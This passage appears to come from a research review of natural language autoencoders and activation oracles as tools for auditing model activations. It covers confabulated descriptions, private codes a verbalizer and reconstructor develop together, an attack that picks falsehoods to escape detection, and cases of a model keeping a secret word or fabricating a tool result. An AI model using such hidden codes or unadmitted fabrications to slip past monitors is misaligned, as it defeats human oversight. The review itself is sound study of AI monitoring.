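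The same team found that reinforcement learning does remove some of what a warm start puts in. In one run, they ended every warm-start description with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". The warm-started verbalizer repeated the sentence, but it disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run. In another run, Claude expressed a love of Carthage in the warm-start descriptions through metaphors, such as comparing the structure of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of the verbalizer's descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. By the end, only two in 1,000 did, and neither mention was admiring.

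Descriptions in these runs could have at most 150 tokens, and a sentence that appears in every description takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another. That explains why the Carthage sentence disappeared but Claude's false statements, which differed from passage to passage and could still help, did not. A bias in the warm start would probably survive for the same reason if it varied with the input. For example, if Claude's examples had wrongly attributed suspicion to the model whenever a scenario looked staged, the word "suspicion" would have helped the reconstructor by marking those scenarios.

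The researchers suggest two explanations for how nearly worthless descriptions can reconstruct activations so well. One is that a few true details account for most of the reconstruction. Claude almost always quoted the last word correctly, even when it was told to make everything false. In earlier experiments, deleting a description's final paragraph, which deals with the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely changed it. An NLA trained on the final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

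The other explanation is that the false statements vary predictably with the subject. When asked to lie, Claude tends to tell different lies about textiles than about Beethoven, and the reconstructor can learn which lies go with which subjects. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on numbers chosen by another model picks up that model's favourite animal. They did not test this explanation directly.

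Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and the team trained on only 20,000 documents. Even their normal NLA wrote far fewer true claims than the one Anthropic built for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet Anthropic's had the lower FVE, 0.61 against 0.70, so ranking the two by FVE would have put the wrong one first.

### Changing one claim

A low overall rate of true claims leaves open which claims the reconstructor relies on. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* tests claims one at a time. The test starts from the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the activation, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Reconstructions may resemble any activation to some extent, so the test first measures their average similarity to the wrong activations, called the floor, and rescales:

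score = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction matches the original activation no better than it matches a random one, and a score of 1 means it matches perfectly. A language model then changes only one claim in the description, such as "eight legs" to "six legs". The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the edited text, and the claim counts as grounded if the score drops by more than a set threshold.

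With invented numbers, let the floor be 0.25 and let the cosine be 0.88 before the edit and 0.875 after it. The scores are

(0.88 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.840

(0.875 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.833

The drop is 0.007, below the lowest threshold the study used, 0.02. The claim about the legs is not grounded, and the verbalizer could have written either number at almost no cost. (The floor in the actual experiment was close to zero.)

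The study applied this test to 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The activations could be reconstructed well from the descriptions, with a score of 0.84, but only 4.2% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

The results depend heavily on the quality of the edits. The study compared two editing models, one of which made a clean edit only 68% of the time. When it failed, it usually rewrote neighbouring text as well, and these extra changes made about seven times as many claims look grounded. The published figures come from the other model, whose edits were clean 99% of the time.

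Even so, 2% is a lower bound. The reconstructor responds weakly even to information that is present. In a control, the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The method also misses small effects, because the threshold has to be higher than random variation, which reaches about 0.017. And a description may make the same point twice, so changing one mention leaves the other in place.

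According to the paper, the reconstructor mostly uses the gist of the text. Linear probes on the same activations recovered the general meaning of the input about three times as accurately as specific facts, and were poor at both when given a single activation. If the activation contains few names and numbers in readable form, a verbalizer that has learned to write them has to get them from somewhere else.

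A true text can also score poorly. When the reconstructor was given the original input, which is by definition true of itself, the score was only 0.27. The paper judges that less than half of the gap arises because the reconstructor was trained on descriptions rather than ordinary prose.

### Changing every name

Another experiment seems to contradict the claim-by-claim result. A researcher trained an NLA on Qwen3.6-27B and found that about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its descriptions had no support in the input. The researcher then rewrote 400 descriptions in two ways. One version changed only the details, replacing every name, number and quotation with another of the same kind. The other kept those details but changed the topics and style. Changing the details lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while changing the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. On Anthropic's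 released NLAs, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103.

Changing all the names at once shows that the details matter a lot for reconstruction, although most of them are false, while the claim-by-claim test found that hardly any detail matters. These results can both be right. Suppose a description has twenty specific claims and changing any one lowers the score by 0.007. None of them counts as grounded, but if the effects add up, changing all twenty lowers the score by 0.14. Replacing every name also removes the repetitions that keep the score up when only one mention changes.

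Names also convey the topic. In one description, the researcher changed "Bing Maps" to "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond" to "Austin", and the FVE for that description fell by 0.89. Changing "technical geospatial context" to "financial accounting scenario" while keeping both names lowered it by 0.003. But a reader can tell from "Bing Maps" that the subject is maps, so swapping the names also changed the topic, which explains part of the drop. The two experiments also used different NLAs and different measures, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

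This result supports the idea that false statements can carry information in a consistent way. If the text is about Mike and the description says James, a reader gets the wrong name, but the reconstructor can still use "James" as a sign that a man's first name came up, and perhaps of roughly what sort of text contains it.

### Deleting claims

The developers' experiments offer the best evidence that reconstruction has some connection with truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the descriptions written by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the input increased it more than deleting unrelated ones.

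This result would be unlikely if the NLA conveyed information mainly through arbitrary falsehoods. But the difference holds only on average. Results for individual passages varied so much that the researchers call the reconstructor a weak verifier of single claims. If an auditor deleted a worrying sentence and the error rose, the auditor would learn little about whether the sentence was true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat with further training, although training might be expected to produce more true claims if they help reconstruction more than false ones do. When they had a model rewrite descriptions to remove claims that contradicted one another, the FVE fell substantially. They point out that the rewriting removes information, but two contradictory claims cannot both be true, so some of the lost information may have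 come from false ones.

An average difference also gives no protection against a falsehood chosen to escape notice. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* simulates this with copies of a small open model, Pythia-160M. An attacker takes an honest description and replaces a true word with one that did not occur in the input. In one copy, a random replacement lowered the reconstruction score by 0.173. When the attacker tried all the available false words and kept the one with the best score, the drop was only 0.022, about 87% smaller.

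### Private codes

So far, most of the false statements have been close to the truth. A private code, like the one imagined earlier in which "teapot" meant spider, would be more troubling.

Nobody knows exactly what an activation contains when a model reads ordinary text, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* uses a small model trained from scratch on 120,000 artificial stories. Each story follows a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, in that order. The researcher reads the activation after the object has appeared but before the activity, so it can contain the place but not the ending.

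In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described Mia at the market, carrying a mirror, who would go on to paint and find a shell. The reconstruction score was 0.94. The effect of changing each word was:

| Word in the description | True of the story? | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | yes | 0.01 |
| market | no | 0.10 |
| mirror | no | 0.11 |
| paint | no | 0.14 |
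| shell | no | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied on three false words and hardly used the one true word. "Paint" is the clearest case. The researcher recorded the activation before the story reached the activity, so the word could not have been a report of the activity.

These results alone might reflect a general confusion between markets and forests that any reader of the activations would share. To check, the researcher trained another reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. The reconstruction depended on the coded words in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8% to 23% with the new one. True words mattered as much as before, whereas they would also have lost influence if the new reconstructor were just less accurate. The false wording was therefore a convention that the verbalizer and the original reconstructor had developed while training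 together. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs, across two kinds of story.

The stories have tiny vocabularies, with only 8 to 20 options for each detail, so a code is easy to form and learn. It is less clear that full-sized NLAs have such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden information by paraphrasing descriptions, translating them into French and changing the order of the snippets. These changes keep the meaning but should destroy any information hidden in the exact choice or order of words. Each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

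The released Qwen NLA passed similar tests in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. Paraphrasing the text kept 89% of the reconstruction score, and replacing words with synonyms kept 83%. Masking the content words left 4%, and shuffling individual words, which destroys meaning, left 37%.

These tests are convincing evidence against a code that depends on a description's wording. But paraphrase and translation preserve the description's meaning, whether or not it is true. If the verbalizer wrote "teapot" for every spider, a good French translation would use "théière", and a reconstructor that had learned the convention could still recover the spider. Writing "mirror" for "compass" would probably survive a paraphrase in the same way. Detecting a code made of false meanings takes a different test, such as using an outside reconstructor.

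Evidence of that kind exists for larger NLAs, and most of it is mildly reassuring. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the reconstructors of the released NLAs rebuild activations almost as well from plain English written by an outsider as from their partner's descriptions. It also cites Anurin, who gave one model's descriptions to another model's reconstructor. The descriptions remained usable, but reconstruction lost between 20% and 60% of what it had gained from reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement from training therefore depends on the partner, though descriptions can depend on the partner's style without being false.

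### More useful and less accurate

A description can contain many false statements and still help its reader. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, from September 2026, measures truth and helpfulness separately. The researchers used Anthropic's method to train NLAs for three open models, and had another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judge the descriptions at regular intervals.

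To measure usefulness, they paired texts that were very similar but gave opposite answers to some question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share every word, yet differ on who lent the book. The judge saw a description and the question but not the text. The score for each text was

log [P(correct answer | its own description) / P(correct answer | description of the similar text)]

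A description that mentions only the lending of a book scores 0, because it would fit either text. Average scores rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within the first few hundred steps, so the descriptions were getting better at conveying what was particular to a text. A score of 1.2 means the right description makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable as the wrong one does.

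To assess accuracy, the judge also saw the text and marked each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It left out predictions about what came next and claims about the model's hidden computation, which it could not check against the text. The researchers combined the share of bad claims with a count of writing defects, such as unfinished sentences and needless repetition, into one index of confabulation. This index rose with the FVE during training, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

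The changes behind those correlations are smaller than the correlations suggest. In the later part of training, bad claims and the share of the text they take up increased by at most 11 percentage points, from a starting level that was already high. Many things that increase during training will correlate with one another, and the researchers leave open whether better reconstruction has to bring more confabulation. The index also rises when the writing gets worse.

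The four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models show the same combination. The table gives the judge's results on three tasks: answering questions about a text from the description alone, picking the text's true continuation out of ten, and checking the claims.

| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they take up |
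|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

One example shows how these figures can be consistent with each other. The input said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of a singer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said that the text was giving someone's real name, but the names it suggested were Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader could use that description to pick the right continuation out of ten, even though every name in it is wrong.

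In the developers' tests, usefulness scores also rose during training, but the rate of false claims stayed flat, whereas it rose in the later study. The studies used different models and judges, so these results may not conflict. Even in the developers' results, FVE was a better guide to performance within one training run than between NLAs. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models at every stage, yet it did best on four of the developers' five evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that differences between the target models make this comparison hard to interpret.

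### Choosing between a true account and a false one

Someone overseeing a model may care less about whether every sentence is accurate than about whether the description as a whole points to the truth. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests the description as a whole with a kind of line-up, using the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B.

For each of about 95 real chatbot conversations, a language model wrote short, true accounts of single aspects, such as what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight altered versions of each account, changing one or two claims, for example "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model, the judge, read only the NLA's description and chose the account that the description supported. The score is the share of altered versions that the true account beats, with ties counted as half, so guessing should give 0.5.

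A line-up can give itself away, for instance if all the rivals contain the same odd change. The researcher therefore repeated the test with the description of a different conversation. The score from this control is the floor, and the gain is how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the right description covers:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Qwen the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma the gain was about 25%. When the judge read the conversation instead of the description, the gain was almost 100%, and still 92% when the true account had been reworded. The judge did much better with the descriptions on an easier task, scoring 0.857 for Qwen when the rivals were true accounts of other conversations. It could usually tell which conversation a description belonged to, but seldom exactly what had been said in it.

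Private codes do not explain the failure. The researcher also used each model's reconstructor as a judge, comparing the vector it produced from the description with the vector for each account. Neither reconstructor could reliably find the true account. On Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's, which suggests some shared convention, but this advantage disappeared and even reversed when the true account was reworded.

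The comparison with the full conversation is less fair to the verbalizer than it looks. The researcher kept only rival accounts that a judge with access to the conversation had rejected, so that judge's near-perfect result was partly guaranteed. The descriptions also came from one activation near the end of each conversation, which may not have contained the relevant details. A linear probe on the same activation gained 17% when the true account kept its original wording, but no reliable amount when it was reworded. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the verbalizer failed to report the details or the activation lacked them.

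A further experiment in the same paper separates these possibilities. The target models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Suppose Qwen answers B without a hint, but D when the prompt says that a Stanford professor favours D. In that case, the hint caused the answer. In a control prompt, the professor favours B, which Qwen would have chosen anyway. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the matching letter, so a reader can tell whether the hint caused the answer only by checking what Qwen answers without it.

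The activation just before the answer contained information about whether a hint had changed the answer. Given one case where it had and one where it hadn't, a linear probe for Qwen ranked them correctly 73% of the time on one set of questions and 72% on another. For Gemma, the figures were 87% and 76%. Part of this accuracy could have come from information about the right answers, since the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option. But that information doesn't help on questions Qwen got wrong without a hint, and on one set of these the probe was right 84% of the time.

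None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They covered the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. Reading them improved judges' ability to tell the two cases apart by at most 8%. Each description came from a single token, and the NLA might have mentioned the hint at an earlier one. An activation oracle for Gemma did no better when asked to "Describe this text", though the researcher did not ask it directly whether the hint had changed the answer.

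## How often are the statements false, and can false ones be caught or trained away?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked individual claims, because a good reconstruction does not show how much of a description is true. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then picked out the claims it could check against that text and judged whether each was true and how specific it was. The text supported claims about its theme more often than claims about specific details, such as quotations. Haiku was generally reliable, though it put some claims in the wrong category.

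One of the texts was about Korean historical records. The claim "Content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" describes its theme, while the claim that it mentions a figure called Jungjong names an entity. A third claim, that the text referred to the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, the dynasty's official annals, was false. It had the right country and the right kind of document but the wrong source. Most false claims were, like this one, at least loosely related to the text.

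False claims were common, but their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this makes it less likely that reinforcement learning directly rewards confabulation. However, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* reports that the rate rose in later reruns.

The warm start is another likely source of false statements. Claude wrote the example descriptions with the whole passage available, but the verbalizer has to reproduce them from one activation. If an example names a king and the activation doesn't contain the name, the verbalizer can at best guess a likely king, in the same confident tone. Later training doesn't reliably undo such habits. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA that started from entirely implausible descriptions still wrote almost only implausible statements after training.

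### What a check against the text misses

All these results concern claims about the input. Auditors care more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their results do not cover such claims.

A claim can be false of the text but true of the model. Suppose a model reads a passage about Georgia, the country, and mistakes it for the American state. A description that mentions Atlanta would count as an error, even though it would reveal the model's mistake. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian is another example. A judge who saw only the prompt would have marked the claim that the user was Russian as unsupported, but the claim was consistent with the model's reply in Russian. A verbalizer can also guess something true of the text that the activation does not contain.

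The error rate for claims about the model's thinking could therefore be higher than the measured one, because the verbalizer learned to write such claims from Claude's guesses, which nobody checked. It could also be lower, if an activation represents what the model is about to do more strongly than a name from several sentences earlier. Nobody has an answer key for ordinary text, so the actual rate is unknown.

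### Themes and repetition

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust themes more than details, and to give a specific claim more weight if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. To test whether repetition is informative, they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim from the final token also appeared at earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

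Neither rule is enough to establish that a particular claim is true. A claim about the theme can still be false, and someone who has read the prompt usually knows the theme already. Repeated claims don't independently confirm each other, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it can repeat its habitual errors. Repeated claims may also be more accurate partly because more of them are about themes, which rarely change within ten tokens.

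Some true information appears in only one place. Bazzani and Mossing applied NLAs to models trained to keep a secret word, and the descriptions revealed the word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else. The word came up less often as they averaged the activations over longer stretches of text.

The results were different when Qwen3-8B had to look something up with a broken tool and made up a result without admitting it. Activations throughout the made-up passage were about equally likely to reveal the fabrication, so averaging over a stretch of them helped until the stretch became longer than the passage. An auditor who ignored every claim that wasn't repeated might still catch the fabrications but would probably miss the secret words.

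### How sure is the oracle?

Researchers can ask an activation oracle the same question many times, which gives them other ways to estimate how reliable an answer is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five such methods. It uses the secret-word game Taboo, because each question has exactly one right answer and the target model never writes it. The study covers four oracles, for Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each oracle was tested on 6,000 cases, which combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target model and three wordings of the question.

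A useful confidence score should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The AUC (area under the curve) measures this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score should also be calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by confidence and calculated

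calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose half the answers have 90% confidence and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have 30% confidence and are right 20% of the time. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. A method that always gave the oracle's overall accuracy as its confidence would have almost no calibration error, but it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so both measures are needed. The table gives the range over the four oracles.

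| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy of the answers | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Probability of the label "very high" among five labels | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
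| Scores of 20 listed candidates | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

The confidence numbers that the oracles wrote did not help tell right answers from wrong ones. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B wrote higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong. In two cases where the secret word was "blue", the Qwen oracle wrote 100% for a right answer and for a wrong one. Confidence measured by agreement among samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Torrielli and colleagues suspect that the oracles still behave like chat models, which tend to express high confidence whether or not they are right.

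To measure agreement, the researchers asked each question 20 times with some randomness and took the most common answer. If "moon" came up 15 times, the confidence was 75%. Bauer and colleagues had also used agreement, keeping only the cases where most samples gave the same answer. Torrielli and colleagues found that ten samples were almost as good as twenty. The best amount of randomness varied between oracles, but five secret words with known answers were enough to choose it.

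Scoring a list of candidates worked best. For each of the 20 possible words w, the researchers calculated the probability that the oracle would write it, then divided by the total for the list:

confidence in w = P(w) / (P(w₁) + … + P(w₂₀))

Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.60, "moon" 0.04 and the other 19 candidates 0.01 in total. If it answers freely, it will usually say "secret", a word from the question. Among the listed candidates alone, "moon" has a confidence of 0.04/0.05, or 80%. Competition from words outside the list explained most of the errors. Almost every wrong free answer was such a word, like "secret", "password" or "yes", or no answer at all. Scoring only the listed candidates recovered the right word in a third to a half of these cases.

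The oracles had therefore extracted more from the activations than their answers suggested. But the method always picks something from a list, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal can't be sure the list includes it. Agreement among an oracle's answers and the probability of the answer word can still help the auditor decide which answers to examine first, but they are weaker signals, and agreement doesn't expose a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

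The study used only one-word secrets, and all four oracles were trained with the same recipe. For three of the oracles, the researchers chose the layer that gave the most correct answers. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% at one layer and 6% at another, and an auditor with no known answers to check against might pick the less accurate layer.

### Vague answers and changes of wording

Oracles often give answers too generic to check. Torrielli and colleagues cite earlier users who tried the released oracles on safety-related tasks and found this problem in about half the free-text answers. For example, when a target model was working through a puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, the oracle described the problem in general terms but didn't identify which step was causing trouble. In another case, the oracle mentioned the letters in "BANANA" while the target was arranging plates around a table.

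The same users gave a target model arithmetic problems and asked the oracle for the answers the target was about to write. The oracle kept producing 10 and 12, even when the right answer was −8369. They also gave the target some problems with a necessary measurement missing. The oracle failed to identify the missing measurement in all 54 attempts, yet it reported missing information for 59% of the complete problems. These were small tests, and some of the failures may reflect a bias towards certain answers, which can hide a real signal, as the default "No" described earlier did.

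Simple rewordings of a question also moved the scores of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' oracles by about ten points either way. Bauer and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" across many cases, because this comparison depends less on wording than the answers themselves do. It works only for yes-or-no questions. For open questions, an auditor can ask in several ways and distrust any answer that appears with only one wording.

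Better training has reduced both problems without removing them. Bauer and colleagues' oracles are less vague than the originals, but they still confabulate frequently.

### Rewarding true statements

The most direct way to get truer descriptions is to reward them. The researcher who swapped the names in Qwen3.6-27B's descriptions added a term to the reward for the share of names and numbers in a description that also occur in the input. If a description mentions Jake and 17, and only Jake is in the text, the share is 0.5. Over 800 further training steps, the average share rose from 0.12 to 0.42, while the FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. The NLA could therefore reach about the same level of reconstruction without many of its false details. But the term counts only exact matches, so a description can score well just by copying names from the text.

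Bazzani and Mossing used a language model as the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 received the text before the activation, four sampled continuations and a group of descriptions. It gave each description a score s from 1 to 9, depending on how many of its specific claims were correct, and training added

β(s − 5)/4

to the reward. A score of 9 adds β and a score of 1 subtracts it. The researchers set β so that this term accounted for about half the variation in the reward. Vague statements earned almost nothing, and claims that the judge could not check neither raised nor lowered the score.

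In an earlier experiment, Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, and the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. For example, one text announced an event run by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as the prize. The ordinary NLA's description wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The penalised NLA's description mentioned only an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely university setting". The researchers therefore used the judge only for 50 extra rounds at the end of training. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the descriptions' vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

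Most other scores held up, but the descriptions now mentioned concepts less often when researchers had added vectors for them to the activations of unrelated texts. Such a concept is in the activation but not in the text, so a judge who checks the text would normally count it as an error. The verbalizer may have learned to leave out anything the text doesn't support. If so, this reward discourages the statements from which an auditor would learn something new. The judge also ignores claims about the model's inner state, so those will become more accurate only if the improvement carries over from claims about the text.

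Quoting the input is another easy way to be accurate. Even without a judge, an NLA given activations from twelve consecutive tokens quoted an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version.

Training can also reward claims that the reconstruction depends on, rather than claims that are true of the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports two attempts at this. In both, the training score improved, but a separate claim-by-claim audit showed no gain. The verbalizer had mostly merged and reorganized its sentences, which changed the units being scored.

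### Denoising instead of plain reconstruction

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* proposes changing what the reconstructor does, without any fact-checking. As shown earlier, ordinary training can't reward a true description if the activations it allows average out to nothing. The word "horizontal", for example, left two opposite directions whose mean was zero. In the proposed method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation,

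x = a·h + b·ε

where h is the activation, ε is random noise, and a and b set the balance between them. The reconstructor has to work out which part is noise, and the verbalizer earns more if its description makes that easier.

Suppose the activation is (1, 0), and the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ignoring the two directions further away, the best guess without a description is (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared error of 0.5. The word "horizontal" rules out (0, 1), so the best guess becomes (1, 0) and the error falls to zero. A true but partial description now earns a reward. Training repeats this at many noise levels, because with almost no noise the copy already makes the answer obvious, and with almost nothing but noise the original problem returns.

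The researchers compared Flow-NLA with ordinary NLAs they had trained on the same three models, and used the same judge model to check the claims from both.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA | Share of text they take up, ordinary NLA | Share of text they take up, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 68.3% | 54.7% |
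| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 44.2% | 33.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 41.5% | 38.9% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text. They were slightly worse for predicting whether two of the models would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, and slightly better for the third.

This is an improvement, but most claims are still bad. Flow-NLA mainly keeps false claims from increasing during training, leaving their rate close to or somewhat below its level after the warm start. The new reward is also higher for anything that helps predict the activation, so a false name that reliably signals the right kind of text can still raise it. The researchers add that they ran the models differently, which makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to the new reward.

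### Answers from a short list of concepts

Another approach accepts that a translator may be wrong and makes its answers easier to trace. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, split an oracle into two parts. An encoder reduces each activation to a few concepts from a learned dictionary, and a decoder answers questions using only those concepts. For an activation h, the encoder computes

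h′ = E · TopK(W·h + c)

The matrix W and the vector c turn the activation into a score for each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. E then turns the 16 remaining scores into a vector that the decoder can read. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to fit a particular answer.

The researchers first trained the two parts together to predict how passages of web text continued, then trained the decoder on questions about Llama 3.1 8B's assumptions about its users. Separately, an automatic procedure labelled each concept from the texts that activated it most strongly.

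When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually gave the user's safety as the reason. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half the answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts and responsibility. The label came from a different procedure, so it gives the answers some support, but it also covers full stops and references to future events. The researchers acknowledge that an active concept doesn't show that legal worries caused the refusal. The question had also suggested that Llama might be concerned about itself.

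An arithmetic case is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which would be the right order for dates, since 9/11 comes after 9/9. When asked what else the model was considering, the decoder mentioned dates and times about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error, which is independent evidence that the date concepts contributed to it.

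The short list can also omit important information. The researchers tested whether the decoder could detect that a disguised prompt was about to make Llama produce dangerous instructions. When the prompt presented the request as a dream, the decoder succeeded 50% of the time with 16 concepts, while all the other methods stayed below 30%. When the prompt spread the request over a word game, giving the decoder the full activation instead of the list more than tripled its success rate, but also removed the means of tracing its answer. These scores may overstate how well all the methods work, because results depended on the wording of the question and the researchers used the best of three wordings for each method and disguise.

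The decoder is a language model, so it can draw its own conclusions from the list of concepts it receives. An auditor can see the list, but not why the decoder gave a particular answer. The concept labels are no better than those of sparse autoencoders, and in one test a sparse autoencoder's dictionary contained more directly relevant concepts.

### Training the target model to be readable

All these methods leave the target model as it is. If the activation doesn't contain a fact in readable form, a better translator can't recover it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* therefore proposes training the target model itself, with a method called RECAP. Developers choose some content in advance, such as a list of words, and attach simple linear predictors to one of the model's layers. While the model learns to predict text, the predictors learn to tell from its activations which of the chosen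 words have recently appeared. Training minimises

L = L_text + w · L_predictors

where the first term is the usual error in predicting text, the second is the predictors' error, and w sets how much the second counts. The model's own parameters change to reduce both errors, so it learns to keep the chosen content where a linear probe can find it. To make sure that the model and the predictors haven't just adapted to each other, the paper tests the result with new probes.

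In Pythia-160M, new probes detected 64 chosen words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in an ordinary copy of the model. The model's text predictions got worse by an amount too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, they got clearly worse, by the equivalent of giving the correct next token about 13% to 18% less probability on average.

A verbalizer trained on the RECAP model was also more accurate. When it stated that a word had appeared, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% for a verbalizer trained on the ordinary model. Most of its statements were still false, even though a probe could read the same information much more accurately, so the paper uses the verbalizer to propose claims and the probe to check them. The probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. Against the attack described earlier,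 in which someone picks false words that barely lower the reconstruction score, its AUC was 0.95 with RECAP and 0.51, about chance, without it.

RECAP has to be part of the target model's training, so it can't help with a finished model whose parameters won't change. The predictors also have to be kept during further training, because without them the chosen content became harder to read within a few hundred steps. If the prediction target is badly designed, the error can be low even when the training has failed. In one run with 512 words, the predictors achieved a low error mostly by predicting "absent", since most words are absent from any given text, and new probes could read nothing. The method also shows only what the model stores. When the researcher altered the activations at that layer, the model's behaviour hardly changed, so it may not have been using the information there.

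RECAP's biggest limitation is that someone has to choose the content. For words nobody had chosen, the probe's AUC was 0.66 with RECAP and 0.70 without it, so RECAP gave no advantage. The predictors also need the right answers during training. These are easy to get for words in a text, but developers who suspect a hidden goal don't know which activations to label with it, and they can't choose a goal they haven't thought of.

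## Do the translations hold up when researchers intervene on the model?

Checking a translation against the prompt or a probe can show at most what an activation contains. To find out whether the model uses that content, researchers have to steer the model. NLAs make this easy to set up because the reconstructor can turn any text into a vector. A researcher can edit part of a description and measure how steering with the edited version changes the model's behaviour.

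### Editing the translation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues run the test in four steps:

1. Record the model's activation h at one token and have the verbalizer describe it.
2. Change the claim under test wherever it appears in the description, and leave the rest alone.
3. Give both versions to the reconstructor and subtract one result from the other, which gives Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original).
4. Add this difference to the model's activation at the same token and let the model continue.

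Before adding the difference, they rescale it:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

If h has length 10 and α is 0.5, the added vector has length 5, however long Δ was to begin with.

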